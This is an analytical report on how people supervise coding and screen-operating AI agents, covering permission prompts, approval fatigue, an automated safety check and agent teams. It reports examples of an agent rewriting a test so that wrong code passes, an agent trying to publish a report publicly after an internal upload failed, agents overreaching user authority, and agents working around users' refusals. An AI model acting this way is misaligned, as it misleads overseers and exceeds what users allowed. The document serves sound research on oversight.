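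To avoid stretching a concept too far, Woltjer and colleagues redefined the layers for each aircraft and scenario. This makes it harder to say that ECOM itself has passed a test.

A stronger test would keep the evidence for the mode separate from the result. Raters could assign modes from the first minutes after the bird strike, and the researchers could then check whether those modes predicted a later simulator measurement, such as how far the aircraft strayed from its approach path. Feigh's airline-rescheduling experiment had some of this separation, since the students reported their modes while the researchers set the time limits and judged the solutions separately.

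## Who controls what when people use coding and computer-use agents

A coding agent's harness logs every command automatically, so an analyst can see what the agent controlled at each moment without annotating hours of video, as the researchers had to do for the airline crews.

Suppose an online shop's invoices round tax down instead of to the nearest cent. A test (a short program that checks whether other code gives the right result) has started to fail. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the fault and open a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into her team's shared code. The agent runs the test, reads the error message, finds the line that rounds the tax, changes it and runs the test again. It then runs the shop's other tests, repairs something its change has broken, and opens the pull request.

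The table divides this task among ECOM's layers.

| Layer | Agent does | Agent can see | Supervisor does | Supervisor can see | Length of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Fills in what the request leaves open | The request and any standing instructions | Sets the goal, the limits and what counts as finished | Her own request, but not always how the agent has interpreted it | Minutes to hours |
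| Monitoring | Makes a task list, runs all the tests | Test results and the files it has opened | Checks the plan, looks in on the work, reviews the pull request | The plan, the changed lines, the test results and the agent's summary | Under a minute to about an hour |
| Regulating | Chooses the next file to read or command to run | The results of earlier steps | Redirects the agent by interrupting it | The steps as they appear, if she is watching | Several seconds |
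| Tracking | Runs a command, and corrects it if it fails | The output or error message | Approves single actions, or lets them all through | Each command and its output | A few seconds or less |

This allocation is an interpretation, since the makers of coding agents do not describe their products in ECOM's terms. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) takes a related but more general approach, drawing on Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book to model a person and an AI agent as one joint cognitive system.

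The boundary between the two lowest layers is less clear than in a car, because a language model usually chooses a step and writes the command for it in the same output. A separate tracking loop appears only when a command fails and the agent tries a corrected version.

Suppose an error in targeting leads the agent to change the test so that it expects the wrongly rounded amount. The agent has pursued a passing test, but the developer wanted correct invoices and forgot to tell it not to change the test. Every command succeeds and every test passes, so she has to read the changed lines to find the error.

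Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides the best measurement of who decides what. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Planning corresponds to the targeting layer and part of the monitoring layer, and execution corresponds to the regulating and tracking layers.

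The split fits the table fairly well, though the agent still made 30 percent of the planning decisions. That figure may be an underestimate, because the classifier could not count assumptions the agent never wrote down.

Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The number rose to about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions. It also rose with the user's knowledge of the task, from 5 actions for novices to 12 for experts, so a long run without human input is not in itself a sign of careless supervision.

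### How long agents work and who stops them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users' trust and ambition contributed to it as well as better models.

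By default, Claude Code shows a permission prompt, a request that the supervisor approve one action before the agent takes it. Users can turn these prompts off. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

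The table lists the commonest reasons for a stop on each side, as classified by Anthropic's own model.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
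| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, public collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. By September 2026, the median Claude Code turn in this collection lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent had written.

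The two studies disagree about whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted. The difference surprised them, and they did not explain it. Open-source developers who volunteer their logs may work differently from other users, and the two studies may have counted clarifying questions differently. Until somebody applies one definition to both sets of logs, the agent's questions are a doubtful safeguard.

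Ten actions in 45 seconds is roughly one every four or five seconds, though this estimate combines an average from one study with a median from another. A person can hardly read a command, work out its effects and stop it in that time. The tracking layer therefore normally has a tempo mismatch, meaning that an agent's loops complete faster than its supervisor can notice, judge and intervene. Waymo's remote staff are in a similar position and leave tracking to the car.

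### Have supervisors moved up or let go?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approvals and interruptions as a change of strategy. In its view, users start by checking every action beforehand, and with experience they let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something needs redirecting. On this reading, they have moved up from tracking to monitoring in ECOM's terms. Alternatively, they may have stopped exercising control at the lower layers and replaced it with little else.

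The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of active monitoring than it seems. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person who acts as a gate, whose contribution the process needs in order to continue, from one who acts as a switch and can redirect a process that runs anyway. Auto-approval turns the supervisor from a gate into a switch. A supervisor who answers permission prompts can reject a bad command without interrupting the agent, but once the prompts are off, interrupting is the only way to stop one. Interruptions would therefore increase somewhat even if people paid the same amount of attention as before.

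Interruptions are also rare compared with the number of actions. A rate of 9 percent is about one interruption every 11 turns. With ten actions per turn and four turns per session, that's about one every 110 actions, or roughly one every three sessions. Only about a third of the interruptions were clearly made to correct, inform or redirect the agent.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Many gave it small tasks, checked the result afterwards and treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before the longest agent turns became much longer, so habits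 may have changed since.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each and asked them to draw how they supervised. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. While waiting, one planned the next task, and another did other work or watched YouTube. Park and colleagues also analysed online discussions among developers, and in a first sample of 30 threads they marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work, 204 about planning, 74 about waiting and 73 about monitoring. These counts reflect what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time.

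Supervisors seem to have moved much of their effort to the beginning and end of a turn, so the agent mostly monitors itself in the middle. That hardly matters in a turn of 20 or 45 seconds, but in a turn of 55 minutes, a wrong assumption in the first few minutes can affect everything that follows.

Supervisors can regain some of the lost control without watching the agent. Automated tests catch certain errors, and one of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others kept the default settings. Users also often object when they review the work afterwards. In the collection by Baumann and colleagues, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts.

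Such corrections come late, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk (2026)*, a safety analysis, warns that delay can make an otherwise valid control action ineffective. The developer can reject a bad pull request an hour later with little harm, but she can't take back a message that the agent has already sent to a customer.

The logs do not show how much people watch. A developer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who is not looking. Baum and Laux note that a watcher who does not intervene makes no causal difference to the output, even if they would have stopped a bad one. The interruption rate also does not show how often people should have interrupted.

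The published averages also do not show whether the people who auto-approve are the same people who interrupt more. Users who reach 750 sessions are a selected group, because those who disliked the tool had probably given up by then. Researchers could plant errors partway through some runs and record who stopped them and how soon.

### Agents that operate a screen

A computer-use agent works through the same display as a person. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a click at certain coordinates or some text to type, and the harness carries out the action and takes another screenshot.

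Suppose a clinic receptionist asks such an agent to move a patient's scan to Thursday on a hospital's booking website and to tell the patient. The receptionist sets the target. The agent plans a route through the site and checks the booking at the end (monitoring), chooses the next page or field (regulating), and clicks and types (tracking). Control is divided almost as it was for the pull request, but the agent is harder to supervise.

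Feedback is harder to read when an agent works through a screen than when it runs commands. A command that fails usually returns an error message, while a click that misses may only produce a screenshot identical to the last one. A slow page looks the same, and an agent that clicks again might submit the form twice. The record can also be hard for a supervisor to read, because a logged click means very little without the screenshot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author (2026)*, which compares coding agents' plans and reports with their logged actions, left out one dataset of screen-based work because the dataset recorded only the type and coordinates of each action, with no text from the agent.

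The agent's actions also reach systems the supervisor does not control. The coding agent can work on a separate copy of the shop's code until somebody merges the change, but the booking agent works directly on the hospital's records. The hospital may give Thursday's slot or the old one to someone else within minutes. Data & Society (2026), a research institute that studied the oversight of agents in a biology laboratory, warns that small mistakes spread quickly because agents are fast and can act across many systems.

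Fewer of these actions can be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, so the figure may be too low for agents that operate websites. At that rate, a run of 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one irreversible action if they were spread evenly, though in practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

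Planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards suits coding, because a pull request keeps a change from taking effect until somebody has reviewed it. The booking agent needs a gate just before the step that commits the change, but that gate is hard to place. A harness can check a command's text against a list of dangerous commands, but clicks on "Confirm" and "Cancel" differ only in their coordinates unless the harness also interprets the screen. Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and compare the results before releasing them.

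### One supervisor and several agents

A developer waiting on one agent can start another. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science (2026)* describes supervising multiple agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, which calls for clear rules about when an agent should pause and ask for help.

Review time limits how many agents a developer can supervise. If each agent works for 10 minutes and its result takes 3 minutes to review, each agent takes up 3 of every 13 minutes of the developer's time. She can keep up with four agents but not five, and with four she has one minute in 13 left to watch any of them work.

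Better tools can help people run more agents, but perhaps not control them better. *ParallelPilot (2026)* reports a 16-person test of an interface for running several coding agents at once. Participants finished more tasks, ran more agents and spent less effort keeping track of them. But they did not report more control, and some felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking.

Many people now supervise a team of agents that they did not set up themselves. In 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent handed at least one task to another agent. The person's request then passes through an extra layer of delegation, and each agent may be responsible for only part of the result.

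*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a division affects safety. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

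The two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 patients used for testing, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of those cases required treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. A budget of $1,000 per patient was enough to treat only 14. The agents had to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The gap also varied by task. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

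Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they discovered it. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

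In ECOM's terms, this is a missing loop. Each agent regulated and tracked its own part of the program, and all of them knew the 95 percent target, but in many team runs nobody compared the whole program with that target. Similarly, everyone in Flight 214's cockpit could see the 137-knot target on the control panel, but no one was working to keep the plane at that speed.

The remedies fit this description. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, allowing it to change any part of the program, and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everybody. The lead took over monitoring the program as a whole. The document alone helped modestly without making agents test more often, so it probably worked by making their choices more cautious, which is closer to targeting.

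The evidence for the mechanism is good but incomplete. In the news task, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The language model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each sepsis run, which could have biased the labels towards the results, although it had to support each label with a quotation. All the agents were Claude models, and no person supervised them during the work. The findings suggest that a team of agents may leave the combined result unchecked unless a human supervisor checks it or assigns the job.

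### Other models with loops inside loops

Park and colleagues rearranged Thomas Sheridan's older account of supervision, in which a person plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. Their version has seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating the written guidance for later tasks. Loops connect the stages. For instance, a developer who finds the altered invoice test during review either instructs the agent again or fixes the test herself, then reviews the result again.

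This model puts the supervisor in one stage at a time, much as Michon's account put a driver on one level. It describes one person's attention reasonably well and shows the wait that ECOM's layers would hide, but it leaves out the loops that the agent runs meanwhile.

Baum and Laux classify people by their causal role and by when they can act. If the shop's rules require the developer to approve the pull request before anyone merges it, she is a gate for the merge. She is a switch while the agent works, and when she revises its standing instructions between tasks, she exercises what they call anticipatory oversight. Unlike ECOM, their scheme makes it clear that if she does nothing, the change waits when she is a gate, but the work continues when she is a switch.

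*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes a single loop shared by a person and a machine. Both contribute to the loop's input, to the reference they compare the situation with, and to the output, and any of these can contain smaller loops. For example, the developer knows the tax rules, while the agent has the code and the error message. Their references need not be identical but should not contradict each other, as they do when the developer wants correct invoices and the agent works toward a passing test. In ECOM, this is an error in targeting. With Schrills and Franke's model, one can also ask how the two references came to differ.

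They present their model as a framework for design and say that its predictions still need testing. Applying the layers to agents is also untested, and raters might well disagree about whether an activity counts as regulating or tracking, because the boundary between the two is blurred.

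## Permission prompts and the trade-off between speed and care

A permission prompt removes the tempo mismatch while the agent waits for its supervisor to answer. But the pause helps only if the supervisor uses it to think, and a developer who thinks hard about every command loses much of the time she hoped to save. Hollnagel's 2009 book *The ETTO Principle* is about this kind of conflict. ETTO stands for efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, his principle that people constantly balance saving time and effort against being careful.

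### Why one shortcut brings both success and failure

Hollnagel's 2013 slides, which share the title *The ETTO Principle* with his book, divide work into time to think and time to do. People who think for too long may have no time left to act, and people who think too little may act on a wrong assumption. Nobody can maximise both, and an activity fails without a minimum of each. COCOM describes the same pressure by comparing time needed with time available, and the trade-off describes how people respond to it.

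They mostly respond with rules of thumb. Hounsgaard (2018), in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, lists 17, including "It looks fine", "It normally works" and "It will be checked later by someone else". In one of her examples, a general practitioner read only the headings of CT scan reports, which had always worked and left more time for other patients. The hospital's procedure was to cover only the suspected cancer in the headings, so an unrelated finding that needed treatment would appear only in the text below. The specialists who received the referral normally did not look at the scan either, partly because the hospital and the practitioner had already checked it. Each shortcut was reasonable given what people believed about their colleagues, but together the shortcuts could mean that nobody acted on a finding.

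Shortcuts can save a lot of time. Hollnagel's slides show an air traffic controller cutting a radio call from 4.7 seconds to 3.0 by dropping some standard wording. A busy approach frequency carries more than 700 calls an hour, so saving one second on each call frees over 11 minutes of each hour.

The slides also include a case from 1931, in which a circular-saw operator lost his thumb because he pushed a board with his fingers instead of the push stick. He had worked this way about 20 times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, without being hurt. Hollnagel's main point is that success and failure often come from the same way of working, so an investigator who looks for a special error behind the failure may not find one. He concludes that making the trade-off is "never wrong in itself", and that people learn only in hindsight that they should have been thorough.

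That conclusion goes a little too far. Although the saw operator could not have predicted which cut would injure him, he could have known that a slip would do more harm than spoiling a board. People can judge a shortcut in advance by how often it is likely to fail and how bad the failure would be.

### A hundred prompts a day

Suppose a developer's agent asks her to approve 100 commands a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. She will see a dangerous command about once every ten working days. Suppose she stops 90 percent of dangerous commands if she reads each prompt for 30 seconds, and 15 percent if she glances at it for 3 seconds. For the last row of the table, suppose also that she can pick out ten risky-looking prompts a day, and that these include 80 percent of the dangerous ones.

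| Way of working | Time spent in ten days | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 500 minutes | 90% |
| Glances at every prompt | 50 minutes | 15% |
| Reads the ten riskiest each day, glances at the rest | 95 minutes | 75% |

Reading every permission prompt takes 450 minutes longer than glancing at them and stops 0.75 more dangerous commands, or one more for every ten hours of reading. That time is worth spending to save the customer database, but not to save a scratch file.

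She will not learn the difference quickly from experience. On about nine days in ten, no dangerous command appears, so glancing works perfectly. She reaches the saw operator's 1,500 repetitions in 15 working days, and has a 22 percent chance of getting that far without seeing a dangerous command.

Many developers say they work roughly as in the last row. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. Over three-quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee said having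 to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

Reading only the risky prompts carefully works only if users can tell at a glance which ones are risky. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files and found that auto-approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. A prompt shows the command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

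The table also assumes that the developer reviews the hundredth prompt as carefully as the first. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to what one approves after many similar requests. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, both Anthropic and Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability of human approval.

If reviewers tire enough, prompting them about every command can be less safe than prompting them about only some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 prompts perfectly and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further prompt, down to 20 percent. Over 100 prompts, this reviewer would catch about 56 percent of dangerous commands scattered at random. A reviewer shown only 25 prompts would catch more if those 25 included more than 56 percent of the dangerous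 commands. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, so the simulation shows only that the effect is possible.

### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether people approve dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

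Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, a setting of Claude Code in which a second AI model checks actions in place of the user. The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the commands and auto mode blocked 89 percent. The table combines the two results, using the totals and the two disagreement counts (800 and 6) that Anthropic published. The other two cells are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
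|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using them as a second check after auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. A person who clicks through prompts is therefore a weak backup for the automated check as well as a weak replacement for it.

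The testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the fall could come from differences between testers. Those who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among those who saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to make the swap, or how each tester's care changed over time.

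There are several reasons not to apply the 13.6 percent to ordinary work:

- The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a deleted file and may not have known what was valuable.
- Clearly dangerous commands probably suit an automated check better than ambiguous ones do.
- The comparison leaves out false alarms, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

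On the other hand, people who know that somebody is evaluating them usually take more care, which would have raised the testers' score.

Anthropic also designed the comparison and sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It notes that among business customers who adopted auto mode, people using the mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests. These weaknesses cannot explain all of a gap of 75 percentage points, but the size of the gap among developers working on their own code is unknown.

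An independent experiment found much better human judgement. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6 percent of these. They saw only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language with the amount or recipient, which is much easier to judge than a line of code.

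In a second group, a model screened the actions first. It flagged all seven excessive actions and passed them to the participants, who blocked 53.9 percent of them, no better than the people who had checked every action. Some approvals were not really mistakes, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm their flight. Still, in both experiments the model identified the problem actions more reliably than people did. Auto mode then blocked them automatically, while Yan's system left the decision to a person and lost much of the benefit.

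Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If harmless sessions were more likely to be flagged in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if it were no safer.

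### Are people better judges of plans?

Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people review plans more carefully. If that is right, people supervise better at ECOM's monitoring layer, where plans belong, than at its tracking layer, where the prompts are.

The rejection rates alone cannot show this, because they depend on both how often something is wrong and how often people notice. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9 percent. A 3 percent rejection rate is therefore no evidence of carelessness, and experiments with planted commands are needed to test for it. Similarly, if users never reject a good plan, a 39 percent rejection rate could mean that 39 percent of plans are bad and users catch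 them all, or that 78 percent are bad and users catch half.

Plans probably need changing more often than commands do. A command to run the tests is either acceptable or not, but there may be several reasonable ways to restructure a payment page, and the developer may prefer one the agent did not choose. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, because the agent has not done the work yet. Many of the rejections may be requests for a different approach, unrelated to danger.

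A developer will probably also judge plans better than commands, because she sees far fewer of them and can spend more time on each. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that plans and displays of changed lines give the reviewer the most information, while the usual prompt with a single raw command gives the least. The developer also knows what she wants from the payment page, while the agent can only infer it from her messages. Checking that the agent's later actions match the plan she approved is a separate problem.

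Moving the decision higher does not always help. A third group in Yan's experiment did some of the targeting before the day began, by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions went back to single prompts. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw, more than either of the other groups, and blocked only about 40 percent overall. People seem reluctant to commit themselves without a concrete case, at least when they are new to the system and the categories are as broad as "spend money".

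So the difference between 3 and 39 percent is weak evidence that people judge plans better. Stronger reasons for the supervisor to focus on plans are that there are few of them and that she knows the goal. Researchers could test people's judgment of plans directly by planting errors in them, as Anthropic did with commands, and counting how many of the errors people catch.

### What the automated check takes over

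Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes it as the built-in starting mode in the terminal. The table's division by layer is again an interpretation.

| Layer | With permission prompts | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | The person sets the goal and limits | The person still does, and the check uses their messages to decide what they have authorised |
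| Monitoring | The person reviews plans and results | The person still does, with fewer interruptions |
| Regulating | The agent chooses the next step, and the person can redirect it by refusing | The agent chooses another step after the check refuses |
| Tracking | The person allows or refuses single actions | The check allows or refuses them, apart from routine ones that need no check |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains how a decision is made:

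1. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. Version control lets the developer review and undo the edits later.
2. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If it says no, the model considers the same action again with more reasoning. It can then allow the action or confirm the block.
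4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the person.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

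At the tracking level, the check now keeps pace with the agent because it runs before each action it covers, however fast the agent works. The person no longer approves single actions but can still interrupt. A small number of cases, in which the agent is repeatedly blocked, still go to the person. These may be harder to judge than an average prompt, since the person may not have followed the steps that led to them. In Yan's study, participants approved nearly half of the excessive actions that the model had flagged, which suggests that the person's review of these cases is a weak point.

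The check also makes an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, but its designers set the balance in advance. In Anthropic's March evaluation, the quick first stage blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. The second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. But in a set of 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, the second stage also raised the share missed from 6.6 percent to 17 percent.

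In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. These errors concern what the supervisor wanted, so they belong to the targeting layer even though they occur when the check evaluates a single command. A supervisor can prevent some of them by stating limits more precisely.

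With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Nobody has reported how many of these 52 actions an ordinary user would have stopped, so the 17 percent cannot be compared directly with the testers' results. The check has also changed since March.

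At the March rates, the check would block about four harmless commands over the developer's ten days and have an 83 percent chance of stopping the dangerous one, with no reading time. Under the assumptions in the earlier table, reading every prompt would give a slightly higher chance of stopping it but take over eight hours. Anthropic similarly says the check is a clear improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably a step back for those who read each one carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

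A refusal can also be ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from an agent during debugging. The agent stopped asking and carried on in another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether the new way respected the refusals. A user who refuses may be rejecting one command, which is a decision about tracking, or ruling out the whole approach, which is a limit on the plan. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users say which they mean.

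### Does agent design wear down the supervisor?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, warns that using agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them. It mainly faults the design of agents, not inattentive users. Users have to pursue their own goals and police the agent at the same time. Routine approvals encourage quick, habitual judgement, and people do not easily switch to slower reasoning when an unusual request appears.

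There may also be a feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even harder.

The evidence for these claims varies. The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits the claim about attention within a session, though the reservations about who saw the command late still apply. The claim about lasting loss of skill relies mainly on research into other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis.

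Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot learn to supervise agents well. Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, which the table applies to the developer.

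| Remedy | Example for the developer |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | She writes down her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and shows her all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Her employer plants known errors and checks whether she catches them |
| Training and exercises | She regularly does the same kind of task without the agent |
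| Workload and scheduling | She takes enforced breaks, and shares long runs with a colleague |
| Role design | Somebody who does not benefit from fast delivery approves risky changes |

Most of these remedies take time, so they also trade speed for care. Extra questions on all 100 prompts would give the developer another precaution to skip. They make more sense for the few actions she could not undo. Planted errors are promising because they test whether oversight works, and Anthropic's experiment was in effect one large test of this kind. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to rate staff.

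According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, the EU AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including by staying alert to automation bias and overriding the system. Leaseurope says the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

Auto mode fits only part of Mitchell and colleagues' programme. It saves supervisors' attention for fewer decisions, as they recommend, but it also takes away practice in reading commands, so supervisors may be less able to judge the cases that still reach them. The prompts probably did not provide much useful practice, though, since testers blocked only 5 percent of dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Doing some of the work without the agent seems a better way to keep the skill than approving thousands of commands.

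## Approving an agent's plan before it acts

A supervisor who corrects a plan before the agent acts is using feedforward control, like the resident who turns up the heating before a frost. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, so people do use this opportunity. But to correct a plan well, the supervisor has to predict accurately from its text what the agent will do and what will result.

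*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) defines its subject as how well users feel they can predict a system's behavior. An experiment on plan approval suggests that this feeling is often wrong.

### An assistant with editable plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) analysed the work of 248 people recruited online. Each person used a simulated AI assistant, built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, for six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a currency purchase.

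The experiment had four groups of 60 to 64 people. Two groups could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps, and the other two had to accept it as it was. Within each pair, one group let the assistant carry out the plan alone, while the other checked every action and could give feedback or choose a different action.

Three of the original plans were correct, and three had flaws that were easy to overlook. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions in one main step. Because the assistant took only one action per step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants could prevent this by splitting the step, as a tutorial had shown them.

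Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as well calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. Between 75 and 97 percent of each group had well-calibrated trust in the originally correct plans, but only 3 to 27 percent did in the flawed ones. The option to edit made no significant difference, except that it slightly worsened calibration for one correct plan. One participant had mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

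This standard is for grading the text of the plan, but a supervisor needs to predict the result. The table compares trust with results for the group that could neither edit the plan nor check the actions. The trust figures are calculated from the published calibration scores.

| Task | Original plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
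| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
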